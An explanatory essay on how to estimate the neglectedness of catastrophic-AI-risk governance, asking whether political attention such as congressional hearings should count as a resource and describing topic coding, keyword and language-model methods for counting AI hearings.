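# Measuring political attention and salience as a resource in estimates of how neglected AI governance is

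## Neglectedness and political attention: the basic ideas

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources already go to a problem, and so of how much extra work or money is likely to add. Foundations, researchers and people choosing careers use it to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually count money and full-time workers but seldom political attention, which is the limited time and effort that governments, legislators, media and voters give to an issue.

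Leaving political attention out of an estimate of neglectedness may hardly matter for an obscure disease. AI is harder, because legislators hold hearings on it, ministers make speeches about it and newspapers cover it all the time. A count of staff and grants can show that very few people work on preventing an AI catastrophe even while politicians talk about AI constantly, and an estimate of neglectedness has to account for both.

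### The three-factor formula

The usual method comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the most productive ways of doing good. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky. He developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that grew into the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky rated causes by importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, turned the three into a formula. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours later published its own version, which calls them scale, solvability and neglectedness.

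In that version, which 80,000 Hours set out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the quantity of interest is the good that one more person or dollar would do. Nobody can observe this directly, so the formula splits it into parts:

good done per extra person or dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

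The estimate multiplies three terms, which are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. For solvability, an estimator in practice guesses what fraction of the problem would go away if the resources doubled. When the three terms are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave good done per person or dollar.

Only the neglectedness term depends directly on what others are doing. Another $1 million a year increases spending by 1 percent on a problem that already gets $100 million, but by only 0.01 percent on one that gets $10 billion. Gaps this large are common. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected.

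A high score on one term is not enough to make a cause a priority. Mass vaccination of children is among the most effective ways to improve global health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours doubts that it is a top opportunity for a new donor.

### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less effective ones for later funding. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, gives vaccination as an example. The Disease Control Priorities project, which compares the costs of health measures, estimated that in the 2000s, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa would save lives for roughly $300 each at 2025 prices. Organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have since taken most of those opportunities,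 and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

How fast returns diminish is less certain. The common assumption is that they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. Suppose two problems of equal scale receive $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and doubling the money would solve a tenth of either. An extra $1 million would then solve about 0.014 percent of the first problem and a tenth as much, about 0.0014 percent, of the second.

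Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why a whole field might behave this way, and gives lobbying for a range of related policy changes as one example. He assumes that a field contains many separate tasks, that their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, and that hard tasks are no more valuable on average than easy ones. If people do the easy tasks first, they then move on to tasks that take ten times as much effort for about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds about the same amount of progress.

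The pattern roughly holds when people choose their tasks badly. In one of his spreadsheet models, 100 equally valuable tasks each take 5 percent more work than the one before, and people work on all of them at once. When total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the value of further effort falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

Two of his conditions may not hold for AI policy. The approximation is weakest near the beginning and end of a field, and the governance of advanced AI is young. It also fails if one success is worth far more than the next best, which could be true if a single statute or treaty produced most of the benefit. 80,000 Hours adds that returns can even increase while fewer than a hundred people work on an issue.

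The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* objects more generally that diminishing returns don't guarantee that a neglected problem offers more impact per dollar. Even if returns diminish on every problem, they may be much higher on one problem than on another at every level of funding, so a dollar can still do more on the crowded problem. Neglectedness is a guide only between problems that are otherwise alike, which is why the formula has two other terms.

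### An agenda with limited room

Political scientists had a theory of scarce attention well before anyone applied the three-factor formula to AI. In this theory, the scarce resource is room on the agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously considering at a given time. In a 1988 paper on how social problems rise and fall, Hilgartner and Bosk argued that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas have finite "carrying capacities". Problems, and the people who promote them, compete to get in and stay in.

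In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) studied how issues have competed for attention in American government since the Second World War, partly by counting congressional hearings. They argue that Washington has plenty of information and that the difficulty is choosing what to act on. An issue that gets onto the agenda displaces others. A warning that leads to action in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a busy one, so the attention an issue gets depends partly on unrelated events.

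The amount of space on the political agenda can change. Congress held around 1,700 hearings a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, and far fewer after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. Committees and agencies also handle many issues in parallel, which reduces competition for attention until a decision is due. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, describes a "serial shift" at that point, from many issues at once to one at a time, which leaves the others waiting.

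This makes attention resemble money, since giving it to one issue means taking it from another. But Jones and Baumgartner argue that nobody can allocate attention in small increments, because a person or political system is either attentive to an issue or not. They also find that policymakers can change policy in large steps once they are attentive. A formula based on the effect of one extra dollar fits attention poorly, because a little more attention may do nothing for years and then a great deal.

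### Attention, salience, concern and support

Newspapers tend to conflate four things that need separate names. Two imaginary examples, a Senate committee and a voter, are enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a legislative committee spends a morning hearing testimony on whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. The hearing is an example of political attention, because it takes time that officials could have given to something else. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. If a pollster asks a voter who doesn't know about the hearing to name the most important problem facing the country, and she says the cost of living, AI has low salience for her. It would have high salience if she named it unprompted.

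The pollster then asks how worried she is that people could lose control of advanced AI, and she says very worried. This is concern, which can be strong while salience stays low, because a person can worry about many things but think often about only a few. Finally, she says she would favour a law requiring companies to test powerful models before release, which is support for a policy. Her neighbour, who has never worried about AI, may favour the same law because testing sounds sensible.

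Salience is relative because, as the political science site Good Authority puts it, people have limited time and mental bandwidth. Scholars use the word inconsistently. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* notes a common distinction between "objective" salience, when important political actors give an issue a great deal of attention, and "subjective" salience, when the issue matters to particular individuals. Here, attention covers the objective kind, and salience means only an issue's prominence in people's minds.

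Surveys also mix salience with concern. The standard question asks people to name the country's most important problem. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared the answers with those to a question about the most important issue and found them very similar. Both sets of answers mostly followed how badly people thought things were going, which is not quite the same as how much they cared about the subject.

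These distinctions matter because the four do not always move together. Jones and Baumgartner's history of American social policy gives two examples. Congress greatly enlarged welfare programmes in the 1970s although few Americans named poverty as the country's most important problem. That share did not peak until 1995, at 12 percent, while the economy regularly drew more than half of all answers. Public and media interest in crime surged in the late 1960s and later faded, but budgets kept rising because by then agencies and interest groups existed to defend them. So government may be active on an issue with low salience, and may continue its work after news coverage drops.

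Policy scholars of an earlier generation often made this mistake by assuming that media attention and public attention matched, as Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) recall in *A Failure to Communicate*. They separate the public agenda from the policymaking agenda, which consists of what officials attend to, and point out that government cannot make policy on a matter without attending to it. Committee time and voter concern are therefore different quantities, and an estimate of neglectedness should not add them together as though they were the same.

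### What estimates for AI governance count now

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, either because people lose control of a system or because someone misuses one, for example to make weapons or mount large cyberattacks. Governance of that risk covers the rules and institutions meant to reduce it, such as laws that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents, government bodies that evaluate models, security standards to prevent model theft, controls on the computing power behind the largest systems, and agreements between states. It also includes the research, advocacy and advice that go into designing these measures. Disputes over jobs, bias, copyright or national competitiveness are AI policy too, but they fall outside this definition unless they bear on catastrophic risk.

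80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that an estimate is meaningless if the definition of the problem changes from one term to another. Counting only the staff who work on AI catastrophe, but every speech that mentions AI, would change the definition in this way.

Estimators count only staff and grants partly because the last term of the formula requires a number of people or dollars, and a hearing has no price. In addition, 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem, and much political talk about AI has other aims. Its scoring table does have a column for active supporters, but a poll respondent who says she is worried is not obviously one of them.

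Informal explanations of neglectedness still refer to attention. Open Philanthropy said of its interest in neglected causes that "we prefer causes that receive less attention from others". 80,000 Hours tells readers of its career guide to ask how many people have heard of an issue, and warns that the problems their friends are discussing are probably already getting the most attention. It then recommends a count of resources as the most objective measure. Anyone who follows the informal advice will rate AI as less neglected because it is so widely discussed, whereas the count leaves that discussion out.

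Congress, ministers and voters now talk about AI constantly, which may mean that the governance of catastrophic AI risk is no longer neglected. Suppose, for illustration, that staff and grants come to $200 million a year, and someone judges the relevant political attention to be worth another $600 million. The total is then four times larger, so under logarithmic returns an extra dollar does a quarter as much good as the narrower count implied, provided that the estimate of solvability stays the same. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so a fourfold difference changes the score by about 1.2 points. The organisation regards a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call and becomes reasonably confident at four. To move the score by four points, the attention would have to be worth about 99 times the direct spending, or nearly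 $20 billion a year.

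## Does political attention belong in the count?

The fourfold correction for $600 million of political attention assumed that an hour of a senator's time does the same job as a grant. Attention could instead change how much everyone else's work achieves. Or it could be a result of advocates' spending, in which case counting both the spending and a resulting hearing would count the same effort twice. The choice among these views affects the size of the correction and can even reverse it, so that more attention makes an extra worker more valuable.

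### Attention as an input

The case for counting attention as an input is that it is scarce. *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and describes attention as a common pool that people who send out messages can overuse at everyone else's expense. The paper is mostly about voters, but officials also have limited attention. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), policymakers lack the time for detailed policy work and delegate it to civil servants, who consult interest groups and specialists.

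A committee hearing on AI-made weapons takes people's time. Members read briefings, their staff find witnesses and officials prepare answers. An estimator would count these people if they did the same work at a charity. The 80,000 Hours definition of direct effort depends on what people are trying to do, not on who employs them, so a hearing on catastrophic AI risk is direct effort. A hearing on AI and employment is indirect effort if it helps at all, for example by leading to inspection powers that an agency later uses for safety.

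A hearing takes few hours of work, though. Suppose ten members each spend three hours on one, and 15 staff each spend 40 hours. That comes to 630 hours, or about a third of a working year. A hundred such hearings would add roughly 32 working years to a field of 1,000 people, an increase of 3 percent. If hearings matter more than this, it must be for some reason besides the hours, such as the power of the people in the room to pass laws.

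### Attention as something advocates buy

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2026) gives an example of advocacy producing attention. Samuel Buteau, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, followed its standard plan for approaching members of parliament. A cross-party group signed the campaign's statement, and parliament later held a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A count of staff would already include Buteau.

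Adding hearings to spending counts an advocate's work twice if the estimator values each hearing at what it cost to obtain. Suppose an advocate earns $100,000 and spends a year obtaining one hearing. The estimator would then record $200,000, his salary plus the hearing, for $100,000 of work. If she instead values the hearing at the time that members and staff put in, say $30,000, the total is $130,000 and she counts nothing twice, because the advocate and the committee did different work.

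Some political attention also arises without advocates. Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, accepts that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's subsequent White House meeting may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all of civil society. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews research on why some policy ideas succeed and cites a 2024 study by Schiff of public attention to AI on social media. The study found that Congress followed this attention when it concerned AI in general or its economic side, but not when it concerned ethics. Campaigners can probably attract some kinds of official attention more easily than others.

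Hearings may also signal future spending. 80,000 Hours has no general method for accounting for future effort on a problem, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. A government that holds hearings on AI catastrophe this year may fund an institute next year. An estimator could use attention to forecast that spending without counting the attention itself as present spending.

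### Attention as a condition

80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness and accounts for it under solvability. One of its examples is ageing, where little money goes directly to preventing the causes, but the much larger field of biomedical research probably produces most of the progress. The estimator counts only the direct spending, then estimates how much of the problem doubling it would solve. That share is lower than it would be without the rest of biomedicine, because other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches.

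The same rule could cover political attention without assigning a monetary value to hearings. The estimator would count staff and grants, then judge what doubling them would achieve given how much politicians already care. But in the ageing example, other people's effort uses up opportunities and so lowers solvability, whereas political attention may create opportunities. For example, a draft law on testing AI models is more useful when a committee wants one.

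80,000 Hours adds that an estimator could instead count all effort, weighted by how well it is directed at the problem. If she applies that measure consistently to neglectedness and solvability, she should get roughly the same answer. This works when attention replaces dedicated work, but has problems when attention makes that work more productive.

### Substitutes and complements in numbers

Take first the case where attention substitutes for dedicated work, so that officials do what extra researchers or advocates would otherwise have done. Let L be the number of dedicated workers, A the amount of political attention, and c the number of workers that one unit of attention replaces. With logarithmic returns,

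progress = ln(L + cA)

and one more worker adds about 1/(L + cA). With 1,000 workers and no attention, that is 1/1,000. If attention grows until it does the work of another 1,000 people, the figure falls to 1/2,000, so the value of an extra worker halves.

The table compares four ways of handling political attention. Here, solvability means the progress that results from a small proportional increase in whatever the estimator has counted.

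| Treatment of attention | Neglectedness | Solvability | Value of an extra worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it in both terms | 1/1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Count direct effort only and lower solvability | 1/1,000 | 0.5 | 1/2,000 |
| Count all effort, weighted, in both terms | 1/2,000 | 1 | 1/2,000 |
| Add attention to the count and also lower solvability | 1/2,000 | 0.5 | 1/4,000 |

Counting only direct effort and lowering solvability gives the same answer as weighting all effort, as 80,000 Hours expected. If the estimator asks about a full doubling of resources, as 80,000 Hours does, the two methods agree only roughly, and the direct-effort method gives a value about 17 percent higher. A more serious error is to correct twice, by lowering solvability and also counting political attention, which makes an extra worker look half as valuable as she is. This is easy to do by accident, because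 an estimator who reads about AI politics every day may already have lowered her guess about solvability before she adds any hearings to the count.

Now take the case where attention complements dedicated work, so that each is more useful when there is more of the other. A simple formula is

progress = A^0.3 × L^b

with b between 0 and 1, so that returns to extra workers diminish. One more worker adds b × A^0.3 × L^(b−1). If attention doubles, this rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, however many workers there are. An extra worker becomes 23 percent more valuable, and an estimator who simply added attention to the count would move the score in the wrong direction. She can still use the direct-effort rule by raising solvability by 23 percent. The weighted measure is harder to rescue, because a total that adds hearings to workers no longer shows what one more worker would achieve.

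The exponent of 0.3 is only an assumption. The formula also implies that nothing happens without political attention, which goes too far, since companies can adopt safety measures voluntarily. In practice attention probably does both jobs. One way to combine them is

progress = A^0.3 × ln(L + cA)

which makes an extra worker worth A^0.3/(L + cA). With 1,000 workers, that value rises with attention until attention does the work of about 430 people, and falls after that. More hearings could therefore make extra work more valuable while politicians have barely noticed an issue, and less valuable once governments employ many people on it. The sign of the correction is an empirical question about how policy gets made.

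### Policy windows

In an influential 1984 book on agenda-setting in the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, and in the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the willingness of people in power to act. Major change usually needs all three to meet in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. According to Cairney and Zahariadis's summary, most windows close before anyone uses them.

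Political attention can shift to a new problem quickly, but a serious proposal takes much longer, because specialists have to revise it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Advocates therefore need to have the proposal ready before attention arrives. This is close to the complements case, since neither attention nor a proposal achieves much without the other. With the exponent of 0.3, a tenfold rise in attention during a window would double the value of the work behind a proposal. The increase may be larger, because Jones and Baumgartner found that political attention tends to come all at once or not at all.

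Some people who work on AI policy already plan this way. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends developing blueprints now for regulation that could become feasible after an AI incident or a startling new capability. But an incident doesn't always make regulation feasible. Signé cites a 1998 finding by Birkland that the effect depends on the policy area and on how organised the people in it already are. It helps if the public is already interested, if the causes and harms are clear, and if organised groups are ready to mobilise.

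Getting on the agenda is also only the first stage of making policy. In Øvald's 2024 revision of the theory, which Signé also describes, the first window produces a commitment to act. Coalition-builders then have to bargain over the policy's content, and the commitment may still fail. A count of hearings includes a lot of attention that never results in policy.

Kingdon's theory also gives some support to the other views. Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, which makes attention partly a product of research. They also describe how interested parties rush to attach their favourite ideas to a major bill once it looks likely to pass. One more adviser may add little by then, though the same person could have been very useful two years earlier. An annual count of workers and hearings does not capture this,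 because work done in a quiet year may have an effect only in a busy one.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie applies something like the complements case to AI in 2026 and concludes that political will is the scarce factor. He argues that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures but fail to use them. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score 59 percent. Governments have not required screening of synthetic DNA orders, although the American AI Action Plan mentioned the idea.

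His explanation is that few people in power have heard the argument. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By his count, 40 members of Congress, or about 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and only about three push for safety even when it hurts them politically. He concludes that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

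The complements formula can show how strong this claim is. If L counts only researchers, and advocates alone generate attention, in proportion to their numbers, then the best ratio of advocates to researchers is 0.3 to b. With b at 0.6, that is one advocate for every two researchers. Segerie estimates that American AI governance has about one for every 3.6, so the formula supports moving people into advocacy. He would like equal numbers, or perhaps three advocates per researcher, which would require the exponent on attention to be b or three times b. If AI companies generate much of the attention by releasing startling models, the case for more advocates is weaker.

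Segerie also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent in roughly today's conditions, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he put it at 7 percent. He has since raised the second figure to about 19 percent, which shrinks the relative reduction in risk from 84 percent to 58 percent. These are one person's judgements, and even if they are right, they don't show whether political will makes an extra researcher more valuable. Part of the reduction comes directly from the agreement, which leaves less risk for researchers to remove, and part from having more time to apply their work.

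Several people disagree with the conclusion. Some readers of the post doubted that existing safety measures would be enough, in which case research is still scarce. Segerie replied that measures such as incident reporting would show whether the others are working. Richard Ngo has argued that raising awareness can backfire when advocates lack concrete proposals, because the energy then goes into racing and founding new AI companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that early action will lock in bad rules written by an incompetent government. Segerie attributes that disagreement mainly to Ball's much lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Others expect political will to grow on its own as AI improves, and think the main shortage will be of ways to verify an international agreement.

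Segerie tells readers to discount his view because his own think tank does the kind of work he recommends. His evidence is strongest for the claim that few policymakers have engaged with the issue. It is weaker on how much policy would change if more of them did, which is what the exponent on attention represents.

### Doubts about neglectedness itself

Critics of the three-factor formula have long argued that neglectedness should not be a separate factor. If we can estimate how much of a problem the next dollar would solve, they argue, we don't need to know how much others have spent, because past spending is only evidence for that estimate. On this view political attention is also just evidence, and it makes little sense to ask whether to count it as a resource. Defenders of the formula reply that the separate factors are easier to estimate and check. This is a reasonable defence for AI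 governance, where nobody can say with any confidence what the next dollar would do.

Another criticism is that some problems yield almost nothing until the last piece is in place. If a treaty needs 10,000 hours of work and has no effect until it enters into force, the last hour is worth as much as the first, so returns do not diminish along the way. Hearings held during the drafting would count toward the 10,000 hours, shortening the remaining work and making the next hour more likely to lead to success.

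The 2023 forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring how neglected solutions are, rather than problems. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction pays for ways to limit the damage, such as research on growing food without sunlight. A single score for nuclear war hides this difference. A single score for AI governance could hide a similar one, since legislators may hold many hearings on testing new models and almost none on verifying a treaty. A funder who scored the whole problem might conclude that it already gets enough political attention.

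Scoring solutions has drawbacks too. One reader replied to the post that a cause is just a cluster of solutions grouped for convenience. Someone planning a career needs broad clusters, because the best solution will probably change within a few years. Another reader warned that a neglected solution in a crowded field may be neglected for good reason. A reader also disputed the post's example of rainforest protection, saying that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. For political attention, a reasonable compromise is to score the problem as a whole but record which policy each hearing or bill concerned.

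### Hostile attention

That record also helps with attention that works against safety, such as when a committee spends a morning on AI rules because its members want to remove them. Climate change campaigns pose a similar difficulty, since some campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it. Adding up their budgets makes climate change look less neglected even where the two efforts cancel out.

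Public concern about AI doesn't guarantee that political attention will favor safety. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed development. Meanwhile, US federal policy removed barriers for the industry, the British AI bill stalled, and EU lawmakers delayed and cut back parts of the AI Act. Companies also have more access to officials. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures Segerie takes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The industry meetings weren't necessarily hostile to safety, but they aren't evidence that the Commission was working on catastrophic risk.

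An estimator can count hostile attention as negative, so that six hearings that advance safety rules and four equally important ones that set them back give a net count of two. In the substitutes formula, however, this makes an extra worker look more valuable. If there are 1,000 workers and hostile attention undoes the work of 200, an extra worker adds 1/800 instead of 1/1,000, which is 25 percent more. The formula treats opposition only as a loss of workers, but opposition also makes each remaining worker less effective, because officials stop taking meetings and good proposals die in committee. A 20 percent drop in everyone's effectiveness would exactly cancel the 25 percent gain. An estimator who subtracts hostile hearings therefore also needs to lower solvability, or the problem will look more promising as opposition grows.

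### The four quantities

To turn attention into a number, an estimator needs four quantities for each kind of event, such as hearings, bills or speeches:

attention, in dollars or working years = number of events × risk share × consequence weight × conversion rate

To include political attention in the count, an analyst multiplies the units of attention in each event by a risk share, a consequence weight and a conversion rate, then adds up the results. The risk share is the fraction of the event that concerns catastrophic AI risk. The consequence weight reflects how likely the event is to change policy and can be negative. The conversion rate is the money or working time that she treats as equal to one unit of attention. If a legislature holds 50 hearings on AI, a fifth of their content concerns catastrophic risk, the consequence weight is 0.5 and each hearing counts as one unit worth $400,000,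 the total is 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $2 million.

Someone who regards attention as an input adds the $2 million to staff and grants. If she thinks paid advocates generated part of the attention, she has to make sure the conversion rate doesn't count their salaries again. Someone who regards attention as a condition doesn't need a conversion rate. She stops after three quantities, with an index of attention (five units in this example), and uses the index to adjust solvability.

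The formula multiplies four quantities, so if each is twice its true value, the total is 16 times too large. The risk share alone can vary by more than that, depending on what is counted. When Segerie and his colleagues searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, they found the word "takeover" in one. A reader used an AI model to look for any concern about loss of control and found 108, or 7 percent. Segerie then looked for discussion of extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence and found about nine.

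## Counting hearings and bills by topic

Congress publishes a record of its hearings and bills, which makes the number of events look like the easiest of the four quantities to find. But an estimator has to decide which hearings and bills are about AI, and her total depends heavily on how she decides, as the searches of the United Nations submissions showed.

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI became a political issue. They address it with topic coding, which assigns each hearing, bill or speech to a subject category by fixed rules so that researchers can compare counts over time.

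### How the Policy Agendas Project codes a hearing

The best-known scheme belongs to the Policy Agendas Project, whose original codebook Baumgartner and Jones wrote. According to *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018), the team works from the annual volumes of the Congressional Information Service, a commercial publisher, which print an abstract of each hearing, and adds records from the ProQuest Congressional database. The March 2025 release goes back to 1946 (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025, *Congressional Hearings*).

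Each row of the dataset is one hearing, held by a full committee, subcommittee, task force or joint committee. A five-day hearing still gets one row, but other columns record the number of days and sessions, so estimators who care more about time than events can count days instead.

A coder then gives each hearing "one and only one" content code. The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019) has 20 major topics, such as health and defence, divided into 220 subtopics. The coder chooses the main policy area and ignores the people a policy serves and the instrument it uses. For example, a hearing on mental health programmes for returning veterans gets code 333, for mental illness, not 1609, for veterans' affairs. A hearing on the tax deduction for home mortgages is coded under mortgages, because tax is only the instrument.

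In most of the project's datasets, two people code every item independently and discuss any disagreement, and a third person decides if they can't agree. New coders practise on older records until they match earlier coders about 95 percent of the time on major topics and 75 percent on subtopics.

Each hearing gets a single code so that the topics add up to the total. Researchers can then see which issues lose room on the agenda when another gains it, which suits the theory of scarce attention.

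Two gaps in the records matter for AI. The published volumes run one to two years behind, so the latest two years of the dataset may be incomplete. In the March 2025 release, those are probably 2023 and 2024, when congressional interest in AI rose sharply. Committees also withhold some hearings, for national security and other reasons. Jones and colleagues list 37,201 House hearings in the volumes released so far, and about 7,000 of them (19 percent) were unpublished at first. Committees withhold far fewer now, but a closed session on AI and weapons is the kind most likely to be missing.

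Because of these gaps, the team advises researchers who study change over time to use percentages instead of raw counts. This is sound advice for trends, but estimating neglectedness requires the actual number of events, which the estimator multiplies by a price.

### Where AI goes in the scheme

The scheme has no code for AI. The nearest subtopic is 1709, which covers computers, cyber security and the internet. Its examples include computer viruses, social media, network neutrality and cryptocurrency. "Automation and technological change" is an example under 1700, the general technology code, and robotics research comes under 1798. The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook*, a version of the scheme for comparing countries, does not name AI either.

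Most AI hearings would not be coded as technology anyway, because AI is usually a tool for doing something else. Under the project's rules, a hearing on AI that reads X-rays belongs to health, and one on AI in drones belongs to defence. Coders treat AI like the tax code in the mortgage example.

When a hearing covers two major topics equally, the coder picks the one with the lower number. The project describes this rule as arbitrary and says that coders rarely need it, but it can reduce the number of AI hearings counted under technology. Technology is number 17, and 15 of the other 19 major topics have lower numbers, including health, labour, commerce and defence, so a hearing split evenly between technology and any of these is counted under the other topic.

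A March 2026 hearing of a Senate Commerce subcommittee, *Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care*, shows how difficult it can be to assign a hearing to one topic. PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care medicine, reports that the hearing dealt with health care, manufacturing and robotics. A coder could reasonably classify it as health, industrial policy or general technology, but no single code would show that it was also about AI in the other fields.

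Hearings on catastrophic AI risk would scatter just as widely. The table applies the project's rules to five imaginary ones.

| Imaginary hearing | Likely code | Other matters under that code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people could lose control of advanced AI | 1709, computers and the internet | Social media, network neutrality, cryptocurrency |
| Protecting the public from AI-assisted biological attacks | 331, health promotion | Preventing and treating specific diseases |
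| A treaty against biological weapons designed with AI | 1605, arms control | Nuclear testing, missile treaties |
| AI-assisted cyberterrorism against the United States | 1615, homeland security | Fallout shelters, terrorism insurance |
| Restrictions on exports of AI chips | 1803, exports | The Export-Import Bank, export promotion |

All five concern the same problem, but nobody could tell that from the codes. Counting everything under 1709 would miss four of them and include hearings on cryptocurrency. The project advises anyone following a particular issue to read the text summaries in related subtopics.

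The project could also add an AI code and apply it to old records. It did something similar in 2014, when it made immigration a major topic and moved older immigration hearings into it from labour. Until the project adds an AI code, estimators have to find the AI hearings themselves.

### Keywords, human coders and language models

The easiest method is to search for a phrase. Anyone can repeat the search and check the result, but it misses some relevant items and includes some irrelevant ones. A web page called *Hearings* tracks congressional meetings that have AI in the title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed a hearing on "court packing", the practice of adding judges to the Supreme Court. The hearing had no obvious connection to AI, and was apparently listed because the House subcommittee that handles courts also has AI in its name.

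A phrase search also misses relevant hearings. The title of the March 2026 Senate hearing uses only "AI", so a title search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it. A search for "AI" would find it, but unless the software matches whole words, it would also return titles containing words such as "air". Hearings on other topics, such as synthetic DNA or data centres, are harder to find if they spend an hour on AI but don't mention it in the title.

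People who read the material can catch such cases, but reading takes time, so many researchers search first and read afterwards. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses this method for hearings. Its team searched titles and descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm" and "automation", then checked by hand that AI was the central focus. The check removes false matches like the court-packing hearing, but it can't recover hearings that the search missed, and it leaves out those where AI was one subject among several.

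A language model can read far more text than a team of people. For its count of national laws, Stanford HAI used a system that the Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, had built in four stages:

1. A browser agent searches official websites for AI terms in the local language and collects the pages.
2. Google's Gemini model reads each text, decides whether it is AI legislation and discards those below a set relevance score.
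3. A second pass records details such as the sectors affected and whether the law is in force.
4. A final pass copies out the passages that support the classification, so that a person can check it.

Staff then reviewed every law the system kept. The process still begins with a keyword search, so a law that uses none of the search terms never reaches the model. The result also depends on the relevance score the designers chose as the cutoff. A newer model might classify the same laws differently, which could change the count even if no legislature had acted. Stanford HAI doesn't report how often the model and the human reviewers agreed.

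In the same report's analysis of government contracts and grants, software matched awards against a list of AI terms, and language models then scored how likely each match was to concern AI. Staff read only the matches that scored below 20 percent, plus all high-value tenders. This saves a lot of reading, but it can let through a match scored at 25 percent, which probably doesn't concern AI if the scores can be read as probabilities.

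### Measuring the errors

Agreement between coders can be a misleading test of these methods when the category is rare. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 hearings are about AI. A coder who never used the AI label would still agree with a perfect coder 97 percent of the time. The Policy Agendas Project's 95 percent agreement figure is a fair test of coding across 20 broad topics, but it is weak evidence of how well the same coders would identify AI hearings.

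Two other measures are more useful. Precision is the share of the items found that really are about AI, and recall is the share of all the AI items that the method found. With both, an estimator can correct her count:

true number ≈ number found × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a keyword search of 1,000 hearings returns 50. The estimator reads them and decides that 40 are about AI, so precision is 80 percent. To estimate recall, she reads 100 of the 950 rejected hearings, chosen at random, and finds two about AI. At that rate, the search missed about 19 AI hearings. Recall is 40 out of 59, or 68 percent, and the corrected count is 59.

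The correction is shaky because it depends on two hearings. With so few, the share of AI hearings among the rejected ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent, so the true total could be anywhere from about 42 to 107. Reading more of the rejected hearings would narrow the range. Those from committees on defence, health and commerce would help most, because AI is likely to come up there under another heading.

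### Witnesses at AI hearings

The fullest data series on congressional attention to AI is Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at AI hearings, which found 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI describes this as almost twentyfold growth since 2017, which is correct but depends on a very small starting number. Most of the rise came in 2023, after generative AI tools reached the public in late 2022. The count then fell by 22 percent by 2025.

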